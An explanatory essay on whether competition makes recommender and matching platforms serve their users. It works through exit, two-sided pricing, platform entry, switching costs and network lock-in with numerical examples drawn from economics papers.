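# Does competition between platforms make recommenders and matching services serve their users?

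## The argument that competition makes platforms serve their users

A platform is a service that connects two or more groups of people and decides who sees or meets whom. A video site does this for viewers, film-makers and advertisers, and a dating app does it for people looking for a partner. Most large platforms are for-profit businesses, so the videos or dating profiles they show first may suit the owner better than the user. Economists have long argued that competition protects the customers of any business, because dissatisfied customers leave. Economists and computer scientists disagree about how far this argument holds for services that recommend or match.

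A video service might have several thousand videos to rank for one viewer. The company can rank them by what she would endorse, meaning what she would still call well chosen the next morning, or by what earns the most money, which might favour videos that keep her in front of advertisements for longer or that have low licence fees. The two rankings will agree on many titles, since a service full of videos nobody likes earns nothing. Where they differ, the viewer sees only the ranking the company chose.

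The argument that competition settles the matter in her favour has four steps:

1. Viewers notice when the service gets worse.
2. They can leave, for a rival service or for no service at all.
3. Their leaving costs the company money.
4. To avoid the loss, the company improves the service.

Competition can make a platform serve its users even if nobody leaves, as long as its managers expect that users would leave if served badly. Jagadeesan, Jordan and Haghtalab (2022), in *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces*, describe the conventional argument, in which users "vote with their feet" and so force platforms to cater to them. They accept it for markets in which firms sell identical goods, but show that it can fail when the quality of a service depends on data from its other users.

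Each step is a factual claim that may be false of a particular platform. Viewers may not notice a worse ranking, because they never see the videos that a better one would have offered. If they do notice, they may find leaving a nuisance. Even if some leave, the company may lose too little money to change the ranking. Suppose it earns $10 a month from each viewer with the ranking that viewers would endorse and $12 with a worse one. It earns more in total from the worse ranking as long as fewer than one viewer in six leaves. Competition increases the number who would leave, but the company can still keep the worse ranking if the extra earnings are large or viewers are slow to move.

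A platform has some reason to serve its users even without rivals. Music services carry more than 100 million tracks, and Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence recommendations*, point out that people who face too much choice may listen less and cancel their subscriptions. A service therefore benefits from helping them find something they like. But to do that, it must also be able to tell which ranking is better. Fletcher, Ormosi and Savani (2023), in *Recommender Systems and Supplier Competition on Platforms*, assume a company whose interests broadly match its users', and still expect its recommendations to lean towards items that are already popular or established, because the company has to guess people's tastes from incomplete data.

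### Recommenders, matching services and ways of leaving

A recommender is software that predicts which items a person will like and shows those first, as when a music app picks the next song. Fletcher and colleagues describe the usual cycle. Engineers collect records of what people did on the platform (clicks, likes, time spent, ratings, purchases) and fit a statistical model to them. The model's output determines what people see next, and their reactions become new data for the model. The engineers must also specify a quantity for the software to maximise, and the choice between endorsement and earnings enters the design at this step.

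A matching service suggests people to one another, workers to employers, or drivers to passengers. Millions of people can hear the same song on the same evening, but a person on a dating app can meet only a few others, any of whom may refuse. A good match for one user can therefore take away another user's chance to meet that person.

A market is two-sided when a platform serves two groups and each group cares whether the other uses it. Payment cards are the standard example, since shoppers want a card that shops accept and shops want to accept the card that shoppers carry. *Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets* (Rochet and Tirole, 2002; journal version 2003) sets a stricter test, which is that the volume of business must depend on how the platform divides its charge between the groups, as well as on the total. Suppose a card company takes 10 cents per payment. If it divides the charge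 one way, 80 shoppers in 100 and 50 shops in 100 use the card, which makes 4,000 pairs who can do business. If it divides the same 10 cents another way, 70 shoppers and 60 shops use the card, which makes 4,200 pairs.

Rochet and Tirole observe that free television and news sites treat viewers and readers as a loss leader, something sold at or below cost to attract business, and make their profit from advertisers. Advertisers don't pay people to watch because they can't easily check whether viewers are attentive. Since the price to viewers stays at zero, the company treats them better or worse mainly through its choice of programmes and the amount of advertising.

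A network effect is a change in a platform's value to one user because others use it. Those others can be in the same group as the user, as with fax machines, which are useless if nobody else has one. They can also be in a different group, as when more shops join a marketplace and make it more useful to shoppers.

Exit means leaving a platform, whether or not the user joins a rival. A switching cost is whatever a user loses or must do to move to a rival. For example, someone who changes banks has to redirect every standing payment, and someone who changes music services may have to rebuild ten years of playlists. Users single-home if they use only one platform of a given kind and multi-home if they use several. *An Instant Classic* (Schmalensee, 2014) uses smartphones as an example, since most owners have either an Android phone or an iPhone, while many developers write apps for both. A platform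 wins or loses all of a single-homing customer's business, whereas a multi-homing customer can shift hers a little at a time. A household with three video subscriptions can punish one service by watching it an hour less each week, without cancelling.

Researchers who model competition usually look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no participant can gain by changing only their own. Driving on the left is an equilibrium in Britain, because a driver who alone switched to the right would risk a head-on collision. An equilibrium need not be good for the participants. Ten friends may all stay on a messaging app that each dislikes, because none wants to be the only one on a better app.

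### Three measures of user welfare

Judging whether competition serves users requires a measure of how well they are doing, and the literature contains at least three. The simplest is based on what users choose, so a video counts as good for a viewer if she picks it and watches to the end. A more demanding measure is based on what she would choose if she were informed and had time to reflect. This is what people usually mean by "user welfare" when they say that a platform has failed its users. The widest measure adds the effects on everyone else, including advertisers, video-makers and people who do not use the platform.

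These measures can rank the same two services differently. Suppose a service can fill a viewer's evening with either woodworking lessons or rumours about a local bakery. She watches the rumours for longer, and her choices suggest that they are worth $3 to her and the lessons $2. Asked a week later, when she knows the facts, she values the rumours at $1 and the lessons at $2. Advertisers and video-makers together gain $4 from an evening of rumours and $2 from an evening of lessons. The rumours rank higher by her choices, but the lessons rank higher by her informed judgement. Adding the advertisers' and video-makers' gains to her informed values puts the rumours ahead again, by $5 to $4. If the bakery loses more than $1 in trade, counting that loss puts the lessons back ahead.

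Schmalensee insists that any sound analysis of a platform must cover all the affected customer groups. His example is a shopping mall with free parking. If the mall were ordered to charge for parking, fewer shoppers would come and the stores would suffer. Some stores might then close, which would make the mall less attractive to the remaining shoppers. This reasoning covers shoppers and stores but leaves out the bakery, which is not a customer of any platform.

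The four-step argument supports the choice-based measure most directly, because leaving is a choice. A viewer who regrets her evenings on the app but opens it again the next night puts no pressure on the company. The baker can't put pressure on it by leaving, because he gives it no business. Advertisers do give it business, and the threat that they will leave may push the company towards recommending the rumours.

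Fletcher and colleagues note that most of the literature on recommenders assumes that people's preferences are well defined, which lets researchers score a system by how far its predictions are from those preferences. But when a person's choices conflict with her considered judgement, the score depends on which of the two the researcher treats as her preference.

### Where the argument came from

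Writers often trace the argument to the "invisible hand" in Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). That passage, which Landow reprints on the Victorian Web, describes a man who supports domestic over foreign industry for his own security and, in seeking his own gain, promotes an end he never intended. It does not mention customers taking their business elsewhere. Smith came closer to the modern argument in another part of the book, *Inequalities by the Policy of Europe*, where he attacked the trade guilds. He wrote that a workman's customers, not his guild, discipline him, because the fear of losing their custom "restrains his frauds and corrects his negligence". In towns where a guild held an exclusive privilege, people had to employ its members however badly they worked. Smith advised having the work done in the suburbs and smuggling it into town.

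Smith also saw that customers need some way to judge what they buy. He remarked that buyers of silver plate or linen looked for the official mark or stamp and never asked how long the maker had served as an apprentice. A ranked list of videos has no such mark to help users judge its quality.

The idea that rivals will undercut each other until customers get the best possible terms is usually named after the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand. In 1883 he reviewed a book in which Antoine Augustin Cournot analysed two owners of identical mineral springs. Bertrand reasoned that if both charge the same price, either owner can attract nearly all the buyers by cutting his price alone, and so double his revenue until the other responds. *The "Cournot-Bertrand Debate"* (Magnan de Bornier, 1992) shows from the original text that Bertrand did not conclude, as textbooks do, that the cutting stops when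 price has fallen to cost. He thought the fall would have no limit, wrote that there was "no solution", and apparently expected the owners to collude. The American economist Irving Fisher first suggested, in 1898, that underselling would continue until no profit remained. He did not much believe it, because each owner would have to assume that the other's price would stay the same, and Fisher thought no businessman assumes that, any more than a chess player expects his opponent to sit still.

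When the argument is applied to free video services, quality replaces price. If two services are otherwise identical, the one with the slightly better ranking takes all the viewers, so each keeps improving until neither can afford to do more. Among other formal conditions, the argument requires viewers to notice small differences in quality and switch services because of them.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman examined how customers respond to a declining firm. They can stop buying, which he called exit, or complain and press for change, which he called voice. He doubted that exit always works. When all the firms in a market share the same fault, unhappy customers may switch between them, and since each firm gains about as many customers as it loses, none sees a reason to improve. Exit can also weaken voice, because the customers who care most about quality,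 and are most likely to complain, tend to leave first.

These older accounts mostly consider a firm with one kind of customer. Jean-Charles Rochet and Jean Tirole worked out what changes when there are two. In their basic model, a platform charges buyers a price p_B and sellers a price p_S for each transaction, which costs the platform c to handle. D_B is the share of buyers willing to pay p_B, and D_S the share of sellers willing to pay p_S. Profit is then

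(p_B + p_S − c) × D_B × D_S.

For any given total price, the owner earns most by choosing the split that produces the most transactions. The owner moves charges from one group to the other until moving another cent would lose as large a proportion of one group as it gained of the other. The split therefore depends on how readily each group leaves. Rochet and Tirole compare the owner's choice with that of a planner who wants the largest total benefit for both groups while covering costs. The planner also considers how much sellers gain from the average transaction when a buyer is present, and how much buyers gain when a seller is present. The profit-seeking owner ignores these benefits, so the two splits generally differ.

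The comparison concerns a monopoly, but competition does not necessarily remove the difference. Rochet and Tirole analyzed competing card associations owned by their members. Schmalensee reports that in their analysis, as in most theoretical work on payment systems, competition generally fails to produce the best division of charges, even when it is strong enough to remove all excess profit. Low profits are therefore poor evidence that a platform treats each of its groups well. The result is about prices for card payments, so applying it to the ranking of videos requires a further argument.

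### What each kind of evidence can establish

A model can prove that a conclusion follows from stated assumptions, and a single counterexample refutes the claim that competition always serves users, but a model cannot show how often its assumptions hold. Experiments are better at establishing cause and effect, because the researcher decides who receives which version of a service. Calvano and colleagues describe a field experiment in which Peukert and colleagues, working with a large German news outlet, found that personalised recommendations raised readers' engagement compared with the selections of professional editors. Engagement is a choice-based measure, so the result does not yet show what readers would endorse. An experiment inside one company also does not show how its rivals would respond.

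Market data cover whole populations and real competitors, but they make causes harder to identify. By one estimate that Calvano and colleagues cite, 75 per cent of what people watch on Netflix comes from its recommendations, but some of those people would have found the same programmes anyway. Likewise, products at the top of a search page may sell well because of their position, or they may have been put there because they already sold well. To separate the two effects, a researcher has to know what people would have bought if the products had been in a different order.

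Court records can show what managers knew and why they acted, which other kinds of evidence rarely do. This matters because companies typically keep the design of their working recommenders secret, as Calvano and colleagues note. An internal memo may show that a company accepted a worse ranking in return for more revenue, or that its managers worried about losing users to a particular rival. But lawyers choose the documents to win a case about one company's conduct, and the court decides whether that conduct broke the law, which can be a different question from whether it made users worse off.

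## Models in which competition gives users the best available service

The four-step argument holds in full in the simplest models of competition. These models assume that each user knows how good a service is before she chooses it, and that she chooses what she would endorse on reflection, so the measure of welfare based on choice agrees with the one based on informed judgement. Under these assumptions, two rivals are enough to give users the best service that any platform could afford to provide.

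### Two platforms that undercut each other

Suppose a video service pays 2 to serve each user and earns 1 for each advert it shows her. Each of 100 users values the service at 10 without adverts and loses 1 for each advert she sees, so a user who sees *a* adverts gets 10 − *a*. Someone who uses no service gets 0.

A monopolist that shows each user *a* adverts earns *a* − 2 per user. Users would rather go without the service than see more than 10 adverts, so the monopolist shows 10 and earns 8 per user. Users are then no better off than they would be without the service.

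Now add an identical rival. Users join whichever platform shows fewer adverts, and they split evenly if the numbers are equal. Suppose also that a platform can change its advertising by fractions, for instance by shortening an advert. The only equilibrium is then for both to show 2 adverts, because in every other case at least one platform would gain by changing its number:

1. If a platform attracts users with fewer than 2 adverts, it loses money on each of them. It would do better to show 2 and break even.
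2. If both show the same number above 2, either can gain by cutting. At 6 adverts each has 50 users and earns 200. A platform that cuts to 5.9 attracts all 100 users and earns 390.
3. If they show different numbers, both above 2, the platform with more adverts has no users. It can show slightly fewer than its rival and earn something.
4. If one shows exactly 2 and the other shows more, the platform with 2 has every user but earns nothing from them. Against a rival with 4 adverts it could show 3, keep everyone and earn 100.

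If both platforms show more than 10, nobody joins either one, and one can gain by showing fewer than 10. When both show 2, neither can gain by changing, because a platform that showed more would lose all its users and one that showed fewer would attract everybody at a loss.

The user now gets 8, which is the most that a platform can offer while breaking even. A service without adverts would give her 10, but somebody else would have to pay the 2 that it costs. The platform and its users together gain 8 per user with or without a rival, so competition creates no extra value in this example. It transfers the whole 8 from the platform to the user.

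If platforms can show only whole adverts, 3 each is also an equilibrium, because a platform that cut to 2 would double its users but earn nothing from them. The proof assumes that the platforms choose only once. Rivals that reset their advertising every month might learn to keep showing 10 adverts each instead of undercutting each other, much as Bertrand expected the owners of the mineral springs to collude.

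### Competition in the value offered to users

Adverts are only one of the ways a platform can treat users better or worse. *Competitive Price Discrimination* (Armstrong and Vickers, 2001) covers them all by modelling firms as if they supplied utility directly. A firm that offers utility u earns profit π(u) per customer. In the advert example, π(u) = 8 − u, since a platform that leaves the user with u shows 10 − u adverts and pays 2. Identical rivals raise u until π(u) is zero, at u = 8.

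Suppose a platform can also spend 1 more per user on a better ranking, which raises the value of the service by 3. Profit per user becomes 10 − u, which is higher than before at every level of u. A monopolist would therefore pay for the better ranking, but it would show 13 adverts and keep the whole gain. Two rivals would also pay for it, but they would show 3 adverts and leave the user with 10. The rivals pay only if users can tell which ranking is better. Otherwise the improvement attracts no extra users, so neither rival pays for it and users remain at 8.

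Rivals are rarely identical, and users who prefer one of them are harder to attract away. Economists often represent this with a model that they name after Harold Hotelling. Two platforms stand at the ends of a line of length 1, and users' tastes lie evenly along it. A user loses τ times her distance from the platform she joins, so a higher τ means stronger preferences between the two. If one platform offers u and the other offers w, the share of users who join the one offering u is

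1/2 + (u − w)/(2τ).

In the original advert example, a platform that slightly raises the utility u it offers earns that much less from each of its current users, who are half the total. It also gains 1/(2τ) of all users per unit of extra utility, and earns 8 − u from each. The loss and the gain balance when 8 − u = τ. With τ = 1, both platforms show 3 adverts and earn 1 per user, and users get 7 before subtracting the loss from distance. As τ falls towards zero, the outcome approaches the undercutting result. Two platforms therefore give users the full 8 only when users see them as interchangeable.

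### A recommender with one user

Jagadeesan and colleagues prove a similar result for recommenders that learn. In their model, each of two platforms commits to a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly picks among options whose values are initially unknown and uses the results to improve later picks. The user then chooses a platform and stays with it for the whole period. Each platform's only goal is to attract as many users as possible.

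Suppose a music service will recommend ten songs to one listener. Songs in a familiar style are worth 5 each to her. Songs in a new style are equally likely to be worth 9 each or 1 each. An algorithm that always plays the familiar style gives her 50. Another algorithm plays one new song and then keeps to whichever style proved better. It gives her 90 if she likes the new style and 46 if she doesn't, an average of 68. If these are the only two algorithms, the theorem implies that competition gives her an average of 68.

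Let R(A) be the total reward that a lone user can expect from algorithm A, and let R* be the highest R(A) among the algorithms available to both platforms. By the theorem, a lone user receives R* in every equilibrium in which the platforms do not randomise.

The proof is by contradiction. If neither platform offered R*, one of them, say platform 2, would be no better than its rival, so the user might choose platform 1. Jagadeesan and colleagues assume that a platform judges each algorithm by the fewest users it could end up with, which for platform 2 is none. If platform 2 switched to an algorithm that provides R*, it would be strictly better than its rival and certain to attract the user. Platform 2 would therefore gain by switching, so the original pair of algorithms was not an equilibrium. In any equilibrium, at least one platform offers R*, and the user receives it by choosing the better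 platform.

The other platform's algorithm can be much worse, because matching R* would only give that platform a tie, and under the worst-case assumption a tie is worth no more to it than losing. This doesn't harm the user, because she can see which algorithm is better.

Jagadeesan and colleagues compare their theorem with Bertrand competition. Their platforms have no serving costs, so the set of available algorithms limits what the user can get, whereas in the advert example the limit was the cost of 2. The theorem holds whether or not the platforms share data.

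### Fees when two groups need each other

Most platforms serve more than one group. Armstrong (2005), in *Competition in Two-Sided Markets*, which a journal published in 2006, analysed two platforms that each charge a membership fee to both groups. Belleflamme and Peitz (2017), in *Platform Competition*, derive his results for buyers and sellers who can each join only one platform. Both groups have tastes spread along a Hotelling line, and the size of each group is set at 1. The symbols below are adapted to match the earlier notation:

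- p_B and p_S are the fees for a buyer and a seller.
- c_B and c_S are the costs of serving one more buyer and one more seller.
- τ_B and τ_S measure how strongly buyers and sellers prefer the platform nearer to their taste.
- v_B is what a buyer gains if all the sellers, rather than none, are on her platform.
- v_S is what a seller gains if all the buyers, rather than none, are on his.

When the two platforms share the market and everyone joins one of them, the equilibrium fees are

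p_B = c_B + τ_B − v_S and p_S = c_S + τ_S − v_B.

Without the last term, each fee would be the usual Hotelling price, cost plus τ. The last term is the discount that buyers and sellers each get for bringing in the other group, and it equals what they are worth to that group.

The sellers' discount equals the value to the platform of the buyers each seller attracts. A platform that draws one more seller from its rival becomes more attractive to buyers and gains v_B/τ_B of them. Each of those buyers pays a margin of p_B − c_B. Each also leaves the rival, which increases the platform's advantage for each seller by 2v_S. Since half the sellers are on the platform, it can charge them v_S more in total without losing any. A buyer is therefore worth p_B − c_B + v_S, which equals τ_B at the equilibrium fee. The v_B/τ_B buyers whom the seller attracts are then worth v_B in total, which is the seller's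 discount.

For example, suppose both costs are $2, both values of τ are $3, v_B is $1 and v_S is $2. Without the discounts, both groups would pay $5. With them, buyers pay $3 and sellers pay $4. Buyers get the larger discount because sellers value buyers more than buyers value sellers. Competition for each group returns part of the network's value to users, and each platform's profit falls from $3 to $1.50.

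In the one-sided model, users got the best terms when the platforms were very similar. In this market, making the platforms more alike can leave users with a single platform instead of moving the market smoothly towards the break-even result. If τ_B and τ_S are small compared with v_B and v_S, the equilibrium in which the platforms share the market disappears. Belleflamme and Peitz note that the market tips when τ_B × τ_S is less than v_B × v_S, meaning that all buyers and sellers end up on the same platform.

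### When sellers join every platform

In many markets one group multi-homes, as when sellers list on every marketplace while each shopper may use only one. Armstrong called this a competitive bottleneck. A seller who wants to reach a particular shopper must go through the platform she uses. Platforms therefore have what Armstrong, quoted by Belleflamme and Peitz, called "monopoly power over providing access to their singlehoming customers". They charge sellers a monopoly price, and fewer sellers join than would be best for everyone together. The platforms still compete for shoppers, and use much of what they earn from sellers to keep shoppers' fees low or zero.

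In this model, competition protects the group whose members choose one platform over another. The shoppers benefit at the sellers' expense, although they also lose out if high fees keep away sellers they would have liked. The German competition authority repeated this account in a 2016 report.

Belleflamme and Peitz checked it by comparing the bottleneck with a market in which sellers, too, can join only one platform. They found that the usual conclusion about fees can be wrong. To continue the example above, let r_S be what a seller gains from a platform before counting any buyers. They assume a seller who joins both platforms gains this amount on each. In the table, a buyer's net gain combines the change in her fee with the value of meeting more sellers.

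| r_S | Seller's fee when single-homing → multi-homing | Buyer's fee when sellers single-home → multi-home | Buyer's net gain from seller multi-homing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6.00 | $4.00 → $4.25 | $3.00 → $2.83 | $0.58 |
| $5.00 | $4.00 → $3.75 | $3.00 → $3.17 | $0.08 |
| $4.60 | $4.00 → $3.55 | $3.00 → $3.30 | −$0.12 |

Only the top row fits the usual account. Sellers who multi-home can pay less, even at a monopoly price, because joining a platform only has to be better for them than not joining it. When sellers must choose one platform, a fee cut has to win over sellers who are increasingly close to the rival, so it attracts fewer of them and the platform has less reason to make it. Sellers as a group are better off in all three rows when they can multi-home, even in the top row, where the fee rises.

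Software markets also depart from the usual price pattern. Belleflamme and Peitz cite Evans and Schmalensee's observation that most owners of personal computers use a single operating system, while most developers write for several. Under the bottleneck account, developers would pay, yet operating-system companies charge them little or nothing and earn their profit from computer owners.

In this model, exclusive contracts, which stop sellers from using a rival platform, hurt buyers whenever platforms gain by imposing them.

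### When an extra platform makes users worse off

The models so far have two platforms, and adding a third may not help users further. In the model in *The Effects of Competition and Entry in Multi-sided Markets* (Tan and Zhou, 2021), more platforms can lead to higher prices, higher profits and lower consumer surplus, which is the value users receive minus what they pay.

White (2022), in *Platform Economics*, explains how the entry of rivals can raise prices. A platform's price includes a markup, which falls as rivals enter, and a discount for scale, which the platform offers because each new user makes it more attractive to others. When more platforms divide the same users, the discount shrinks too, and prices rise if it shrinks faster than the markup.

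Peitz and Sato (2025), in *Asymmetric Platform Oligopoly*, restate Tan and Zhou's price formula. If serving users costs nothing and network effects grow in proportion to the number of users, the formula reduces to

p = (M − g)/(M − 1),

where M is the number of identical platforms and g is the total strength of the network effects that an additional user creates. The unit of money reflects how much users' tastes vary. If g is 0, the price falls from 2 with two platforms to 1.5 with three. If g is 1.5, it rises from 0.50 to 0.75. In general, entry raises the price whenever g is greater than 1.

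In a single group with g = 1.5, the entry of a third platform raises the price by 0.25. Each user also finds a third of the others on her platform instead of half, which lowers her benefit by another 0.25. The wider choice of services is worth about 0.41 to the average user, so she loses about 0.09 overall. With five platforms, however, she is better off than with two.

This reversal depends on how network effects grow. Peitz and Sato assume that each additional user adds less value than the one before, as the thousandth listing for a vintage watch adds less than the tenth. In their model, when platforms are identical, the entry of another platform always lowers prices and benefits both groups. The usual result can also return when users multi-home, or join more than one platform. White describes a model by Liu, Teh and colleagues in which buyers and sellers can join any combination of platforms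 and more competition lowers prices.

When platforms differ, entry can hurt one group even under Peitz and Sato's assumption. In one of their examples, two identical platforms each serve half of group A and half of group B, and earn a margin of 0.10 on every user. Then a third platform enters that suits group B much better. Each of the older platforms keeps 40 per cent of group A but only 10 per cent of group B. They compete less hard for group A, and their margin on its members rises to 1.27. They lose 3.11 on each remaining member of group B, but their profits still double. Peitz and Sato prove that at least one group always gains from entry, and that one group must lose whenever entry raises the older platforms' profits.

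Entry can also strengthen a platform that is already dominant. Ekmekci, White and Wu (2024), in *Platform Competition and Interoperability*, find that a new platform may take most of its users from the smaller rivals. Those rivals can then afford only smaller discounts, so more users move to the largest platform. White adds that this need not harm users in the short run, since a larger network can be worth more to them. Interoperability lets users of one platform reach those of another, as customers of different telephone companies can. In the paper's model, it reduces the largest platform's dominance, and among identical platforms it typically lowers prices and raises consumer surplus.

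### The conditions behind the favourable result

The undercutting proof and the single-user theorem both need the conditions in the table below. The third and fifth are easy to confuse. The third concerns the value users get from one another's presence, as on a messaging app, while the fifth concerns how one user's data affect the service another user gets, as when a recommender picks different songs for one listener because of another's data.

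| Condition | Why the proofs need it | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Users can see quality | A better offer attracts users only if they notice it | Neither rival pays for the better ranking, and users get 8 instead of 10 |
| Leaving is cheap | A platform with the worse offer must lose its users | If moving costs a user 3, her platform can show 5 adverts while its rival shows 2 |
| Users do not depend on each other | Each user can compare the two offers without predicting where others will go | A third platform can raise prices and lower consumer surplus, as Tan and Zhou show |
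| The platform earns only by keeping users | It gains nothing from a recommendation that suits them less | A seller's payment for a prominent place can be worth more than the users it drives away |
| One user's choice does not change the service for others | An algorithm is equally good however many people use it | A platform with more data can keep its users despite having a worse algorithm |

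## Models of leaving: switching costs, defaults and waiting for others to move

The undercutting result depends on users being able to move freely. If moving costs a user 3, a rival that breaks even at 2 adverts can offer her only 10 − 2 − 3 = 5, which is also what she gets if she stays and sees 5 adverts. Her platform can therefore show her 5 adverts without losing her, and earn 3 a month.

She does not necessarily lose overall. Both platforms competed for her before she joined either, and the one she joined may have given her as much at the start as it takes from her later.

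### Bargains and ripoffs

In a two-month example, a user can join her first platform at no cost. Whichever platform she joins will earn 3 from her in the second month, so each is willing to lose up to 3 on her in the first. Competition drives the first month's adverts down to 2 − 3 = −1, so the platform shows none and pays her the equivalent of one advert. She sees 5 adverts in the second month, which brings her total to 4, the same as if she could switch freely and saw 2 a month.

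Farrell and Klemperer (2007), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, describe this pattern as bargains followed by ripoffs. If a customer costs c₁ to serve in the first period and c₂ in the second, and her switching cost is s, firms charge her c₁ − s and then c₂ + s. She pays c₁ + c₂ in total, whatever the value of s. This holds even if she doesn't foresee the second price, because firms that foresee it will still compete for her.

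A free service has trouble paying people to join. As Farrell and Klemperer note, very low introductory prices can attract worthless customers, who leave when the offer ends. If the introductory offer can't go below 0 adverts, the user sees 0 + 5 = 5 adverts over the two months, and the platform keeps a profit of 1. In this example, a switching cost of up to 2 does her no harm, but she bears anything above 2 as extra adverts.

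Users can also lose when platforms make no profit. The platforms may spend their expected later earnings on marketing instead of on better terms for new users. If people choose how much to buy, they buy too much at the low introductory price and too little at the high later price. Farrell and Klemperer add that a firm can exploit locked-in customers through low quality as well as high prices, and that a contract that sets the price doesn't help much if it can't also set the quality. For example, a video service could promise to show at most 2 adverts and still let its ranking get worse.

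The ripoff is smaller when the relationship has no known end, because rivals will pay to win a user even after she has joined another platform. If platforms weight next month's earnings at nine-tenths of this month's, Farrell and Klemperer's formula for a market with free entry implies that newcomers offer −0.7 adverts and established platforms show 2.3. If no platform can offer fewer than 0 adverts, established platforms can show 3.

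Some estimates of switching costs are surprisingly large. Farrell and Klemperer cite a study of breakfast cereal in which households behaved as if changing brands cost them $3.43, more than the price of any brand. In another study, 72 per cent of television viewers acted as if they faced a switching cost when changing channels. Researchers infer these costs from what people choose, and the studies Farrell and Klemperer review generally assume that consumers ignore the future effects of their choices.

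### When switching costs make competition fiercer

Farrell and Klemperer conclude that switching costs are more likely to raise prices than to lower them. In *Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?* (2006), Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi challenged this view with a model in which firms sell different products, the market has no final period, and customers sometimes switch despite the cost. In one set of simulations, the average price fell as the switching cost rose from zero, and it rose back above its starting level only when the switching cost exceeded 4. At a cost of 3, the customer stayed loyal 77 per cent of the time and still paid less on average than with no switching cost.

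Switching costs give a firm a reason to raise its price, to "harvest" customers who would find it costly to leave, and a reason to cut it, to "invest" in new ones. In *Small Switching Costs Lead to Lower Prices* (Cabral, 2008), a small switching cost leads a customer's current supplier to raise its price and the challenger to cut its own by about the same amount. The two firms are almost equally likely to make the sale, so these changes nearly cancel out in the average price. But both firms also gain more from winning the customer, because she is more likely to stay. This leads both to charge less, so the average price falls.

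In *Switching Costs and Equilibrium Prices*, Cabral (2012) proves the result for two similar firms that can charge existing and new customers different prices. His formulas can be applied to the advert example. Suppose again that τ, the strength of users' tastes, is 1, so that both platforms show 3 adverts when switching is free. Suppose also that each user's taste changes at random every month, the switching cost is 1, and platforms give next month's earnings nine-tenths of the weight of this month's. Each platform then shows 2.73 adverts to its own users and 2.07 to users who come from its rival. Two-thirds of users stay each month, and the average user sees 2.51 adverts.

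The average user keeps about 0.13 of the 0.49 saving. A third of users switch each month, so switching costs average 0.33 per user, and the rest is lost because some people stay with the service they currently like less.

Cabral also proves that large switching costs raise the average price. The favourable result requires firms of similar strength, because price cuts and rises no longer cancel if one firm makes most of the sales. It also requires products that differ. Dubé and colleagues found that when products are identical, switching costs let firms charge more than they otherwise could.

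Dubé and colleagues estimated switching costs from the shopping records of 354 households that bought orange juice and 444 that bought margarine, to see which case was realistic. The costs were between 15 and 60 per cent of the purchase price. With switching costs of that size, and even several times that size, their model predicted lower prices than with none. These prices are simulated, because nobody observed the same supermarkets without brand loyalty.

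A change in American telephone rules came closer to such a test by letting businesses keep their toll-free 800 numbers when they changed carrier. Viard, in *Do switching costs make markets more or less competitive?*, found that AT&T and MCI responded by cutting prices, with larger cuts on larger contracts, whose holders were probably more locked in. The switching cost had been keeping prices up in that market. The carriers charged old and new customers the same price, whereas in Cabral's proof firms can charge them different prices.

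### Whose exit counts

The models so far assume that every user wants the same thing from a platform, namely fewer adverts. When users want different things, a platform gains most by pleasing those who are close to leaving.

Suppose a video service earns $3 a month from each of its 100 viewers and must choose one ranking for all of them, favouring either documentaries or short clips. Ninety settled viewers value the service at $8 with documentaries and $6 with clips. The other ten value it at $4.50 with documentaries and $5.50 with clips. Any viewer can get $5 of value from doing something else.

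The service chooses clips because everyone stays and it earns $300, whereas with documentaries the ten would leave and it would earn $270. The ten gain $0.50 each compared with leaving, a total of $5, while the other ninety lose $2 each, a total of $180. The threat of exit works as the four-step argument describes, but it makes users as a group worse off.

The economist Michael Spence analysed this distortion in 1975 for a monopolist choosing product quality. The firm's profit depends on what an improvement is worth to the marginal customer, who is close to leaving, whereas total welfare depends on what it is worth to the average customer. Competition changes which customers are marginal, but it does not ensure that they value improvements as the average customer does.

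Customers who could easily switch can also benefit loyal ones. Arie and Grieco's *Who Pays for Switching Costs?* studies low switching costs. As Cabral summarises the argument, the customers who could easily switch lead a firm to cut its price, even though it then earns less from loyal buyers, who pay the same price.

That protection weakens if the platform can treat each user differently. A service that personalises its ranking can show documentaries to the ninety and clips to the ten, which removes the conflict in the example. But if it can also tell who is settled, it can show those viewers more adverts. The ninety would put up with an extra $3 worth of adverts before leaving.

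### Waiting for others to move

Network effects can keep people on a platform even when moving is free. Suppose a social network is worth 5 to each user on its own merits, plus 6 if everyone else is there. A rival is worth 8, plus the same 6. Before any adverts, everyone gets 11 on the first network and would get 14 on the rival. But a user who moves alone gets only 8, so each may prefer to stay unless she expects the others to follow.

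In an older model by Farrell and Saloner, users don't get stuck waiting for each other if they choose in sequence and each has only one chance to move. The last user would move if all the others had. Knowing this, the second-to-last would also move if everyone before them had, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier user, back to the first.

Biglaiser, Crémer and Veiga (2021), in *Should I stay or should I go?*, show that the reasoning can fail if people who decline a chance to move will get another. In their model, a large population starts on the old platform, and chances to move arrive at random. A user who moves early spends time on a nearly empty platform. If she can move whenever she likes after first hearing of the rival, she does best to wait until the rival is as good as the old platform. In the example, this happens only once a quarter of users have moved, so everyone waits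 and nobody moves.

More chances to leave can therefore make leaving less likely, the opposite of what the four-step argument suggests. Making those chances come faster need not help either. The new platform would fill faster, but users would also lose less by waiting for the next chance. Biglaiser and colleagues prove that these two effects cancel out when users are very patient.

How people hear about the rival matters more. If chances to move come only from advertising at a steady rate, any better rival can attract everyone in this example. If they come mostly by word of mouth, news spreads slowly at first and the earliest movers spend longer almost alone. Applying the paper's formula to very patient users gives the following figures for the example:

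| Strength of advertising relative to word of mouth | How much better the rival must be | Can a rival that is better by 3 win? |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising only | Any amount | Yes |
| One-tenth | 2.2 | Yes |
| One-hundredth | 3.5 | No |

These thresholds apply when users have the expectations most favourable to moving. Even when a rival meets the threshold, everyone staying is an equilibrium, unless a user would be better off as the rival's only user.

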